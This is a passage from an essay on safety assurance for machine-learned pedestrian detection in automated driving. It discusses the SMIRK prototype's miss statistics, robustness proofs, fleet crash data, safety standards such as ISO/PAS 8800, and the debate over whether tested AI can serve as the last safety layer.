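The cage also raised the number of close-range misses from 165 to 2,927. In the published breakdown by type of pedestrian, 13 of the 2,762 extra misses involved the woman, 203 the child and 2,546 the construction worker.

All the training figures wore casual or office clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected the worker because he looked unfamiliar. If each of the three figures appears in about a third of the close images of pedestrians, the cage made SMIRK miss the worker in almost 9% of his images. That is above the 7% limit, which the component meets only on average. It is also hard to reconcile with a separate requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group, which was true for the pedestrian detector without the cage.

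I would not read too much into the exact figure, <br>

because it comes from a single simulated man. But the mechanism is general: a monitor that distrusts unfamiliar images will distrust unusual people too, and in SMIRK distrust means not braking.

SMIRK can miss a pedestrian in one image and still detect them in time, because it takes ten images a second and needs only some of them. In a similar case, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops a stopped car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, after which five more misses lead to a crash. A run of 14 misses would almost never happen if misses were independent, but SMIRK's are not. With the cage, it missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 m. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The measured share was 2.3%,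 roughly six times as many.

The team also tested the whole system. It braked at the first possible moment in all 25 basic pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. The system never braked for a simple shape. It also passed repeat tests with small random changes, but a system that fails 6% of such tests would still pass 50 in a row about one time in 20.

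SMIRK therefore supports only the narrow claim that this network meets stated error rates for a few simulated figures on an empty road. Borg and colleagues say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and that synthetic data particularly limits what the non-pedestrian examples can establish. Those examples are five geometric shapes, which are a poor substitute for deer, bins and road signs. In the software's documentation, *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson (2022) also assume that the surrounding development process already satisfies ISO 26262, and they offer no assurance for external tools.

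Later work has mostly extended the method. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that AMLAS concentrates on evidence from development, depends on manual work and has few supporting tools. Other researchers are trying to connect a network's error rates to the safety of the vehicle. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a contract under which the network must achieve certain performance figures as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions. SMIRK's developers adapted their performance limits from earlier research and did not derive the 7% limit from a tolerable number of deaths.

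### What a robustness proof would add

Testing checks a network only on the images somebody tried, whereas a robustness proof shows that the network's answer stays the same for every image within a set distance of a given one. For example, the proof might cover every version of an image in which no pixel changes by more than one level of brightness.

SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 × 480 pixels, or more than a million numbers if each pixel has three colour values. No one can test every possible variation of an image, so a prover has to analyse them together. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore has two modes, and 300 units whose mode is uncertain have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Provers avoid checking most of these combinations by calculating a range of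 possible values for each unit. But the ranges can include values the unit never produces, and they tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything useful.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that researchers have verified some narrower perception tasks, notably lane detection, but not a self-driving car's object detector. Faster provers would not remove their objection that a stable network can still be wrong. For example, a network that reported "no pedestrian" for every image would be perfectly robust. A proof around a correctly classified photograph also covers only images very similar to it, and an image of a person in unfamiliar clothes isn't that similar to any photograph in the collection.

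The point that rare cases don't run out is a strong argument against expecting to fix perception one case at a time. It is a weaker argument against measuring how often perception fails, because a large random sample of driving includes rare cases about as often as they occur. A developer could measure the failure rate accurately without being able to list the failures, as long as the roads and the software stayed the same.

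### What fleet records could establish

Fleets make that kind of measurement possible, so their records could support the trustworthiness view. A fair comparison with human drivers has to count the same kinds of crash for both and match the streets and times of day on which the robotaxis drive.

Deaths are so rare that even tens of millions of miles of driving provide little evidence about the death rate. As discussed earlier, cars no safer than human drivers would have about a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a fatality. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but only if the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is roughly the same as in crashes of human-driven cars. The ratio would be higher for a fleet that avoids ordinary collisions but has a rare, very severe failure.

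NCC Group's *goal based regulation* warns that an unqualified safety target invites companies to choose favourable data. It calls for the safety claim to be broken down by accident type, vulnerable groups and rare catastrophic risks, because an average can hide differences between them.

Fleet records also reflect the whole service, including its maps, weather limits, remote staff and any guards on the cars, so they don't show how well perception works by itself. If a low crash rate is partly due to a guard, it is not a reason to remove that guard.

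### A second layer beside the network

Mobileye's rules and Nvidia's Safety Force Field are published designs for a second layer. Neither is a conventional backup guard, and neither shows what is installed in current cars. To judge a particular car, an outsider would need to know what its second layer is allowed to override, how often it does so, whether it has its own sensing, and how often both layers miss the same object.

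*The Safety of Autonomy* proposes a systematic way to assure autonomous systems, including their machine learning, but keeps the old rule that engineers must find single points of failure and eliminate or mitigate them. A detector with no backup would be a single point of failure. So people who want to assure AI directly can still want a second layer, though they may accept one that also uses AI.

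### What the standards let a designer claim

Functional safety standards traditionally tie each level of risk to a list of development measures. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why this approach is hard to extend to AI. The target for the most demanding level of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, is one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put typical misclassification rates for learned models between one in ten and one in 1,000. Those rates are from 2022 and vary with the task, but SMIRK's close-range miss rates, 0.18% and 3.2% of images, fall within that range.

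They also point out that the numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults. For conventional software, the standards prescribe good practice without any measure of how well it works, so nobody can say which measures for AI would be equally effective. They propose an assurance case for each system instead. If an infrared camera detects workers, for example, the case has to include the claim that their clothing lets enough heat through, and the operator may have to restrict what they wear.

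ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is specific to road vehicles. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. Designers derive the AI's safety requirements from sources that include the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, and shortcomings that appear in operation. They can then argue that the AI meets these requirements.

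*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It says this hasn't been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. A designer can therefore follow the standard and still lack a good reason for choosing an error rate of 7% rather than 0.7%.

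Designers can also use these standards to argue that a system is safe without relying much on the AI. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a monitor called FAME as the safety mechanism under ISO 26262. The monitor is meant to detect when the AI fails without warning and put the system into a safe state. The safety claim then depends on how many of these failures the monitor catches.

### How much credit does tested AI deserve?

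In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that making opaque AI trustworthy from within is intractable, while building a safe system around it is difficult but feasible. They want regulators to assess the deployed system rather than the model, and to encourage or require external monitoring, diversity and fail-safe mechanisms. They consider internal improvements to the AI welcome and necessary, but not sufficient.

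In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for ways to bring assurance for autonomous AI closer to that of conventional systems. They recommend causal models of the system and its environment. Such a model might describe how low sun reduces contrast, which leads the system to miss objects, so that engineers can check whether their requirements and tests cover each cause. They accept that some uncertainty will remain because the system and its environment are complex, and they want developers to keep revising their assurance argument and be open about its weak points.

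Both sides want good data, testing and monitoring, and both give tested AI some credit. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, rely on AI layers to reduce the demands on a backup guard. The two sides disagree about whether AI can deserve enough credit to be the last layer.

Without its guard, the three-layer car from the discussion of assurance cases would need 10,000 times as much credit for its AI layers. The driving needed to support that credit would rise from about 3,000 hours to about 30 million.

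Thirty million hours of driving is now a feasible target, which it was not when only a few test cars were on the road. If an average trip takes 20 minutes, a fleet that makes half a million trips a week would need about three and a half years, and a fleet ten times the size would need about four months. But retraining would interrupt the count, and the public would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

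Prior confidence could shorten the wait, and the two views differ most clearly here. Nobody can expect a detector never to miss anyone, so prior confidence has to be about how often it does. AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 organise the evidence for that judgement, but following a process doesn't guarantee that the judgement is accurate. Users of a process could build a record of its accuracy by forecasting each network's miss rate before release and then comparing the forecasts with what happened. Without such a record, Bloomfield and Rushby have the better case for keeping a conventional guard wherever one can detect the hazard. There may be no such guard for the police officer and the school bus, in which case safety will have to depend on tested AI more than Bloomfield and Rushby would like.
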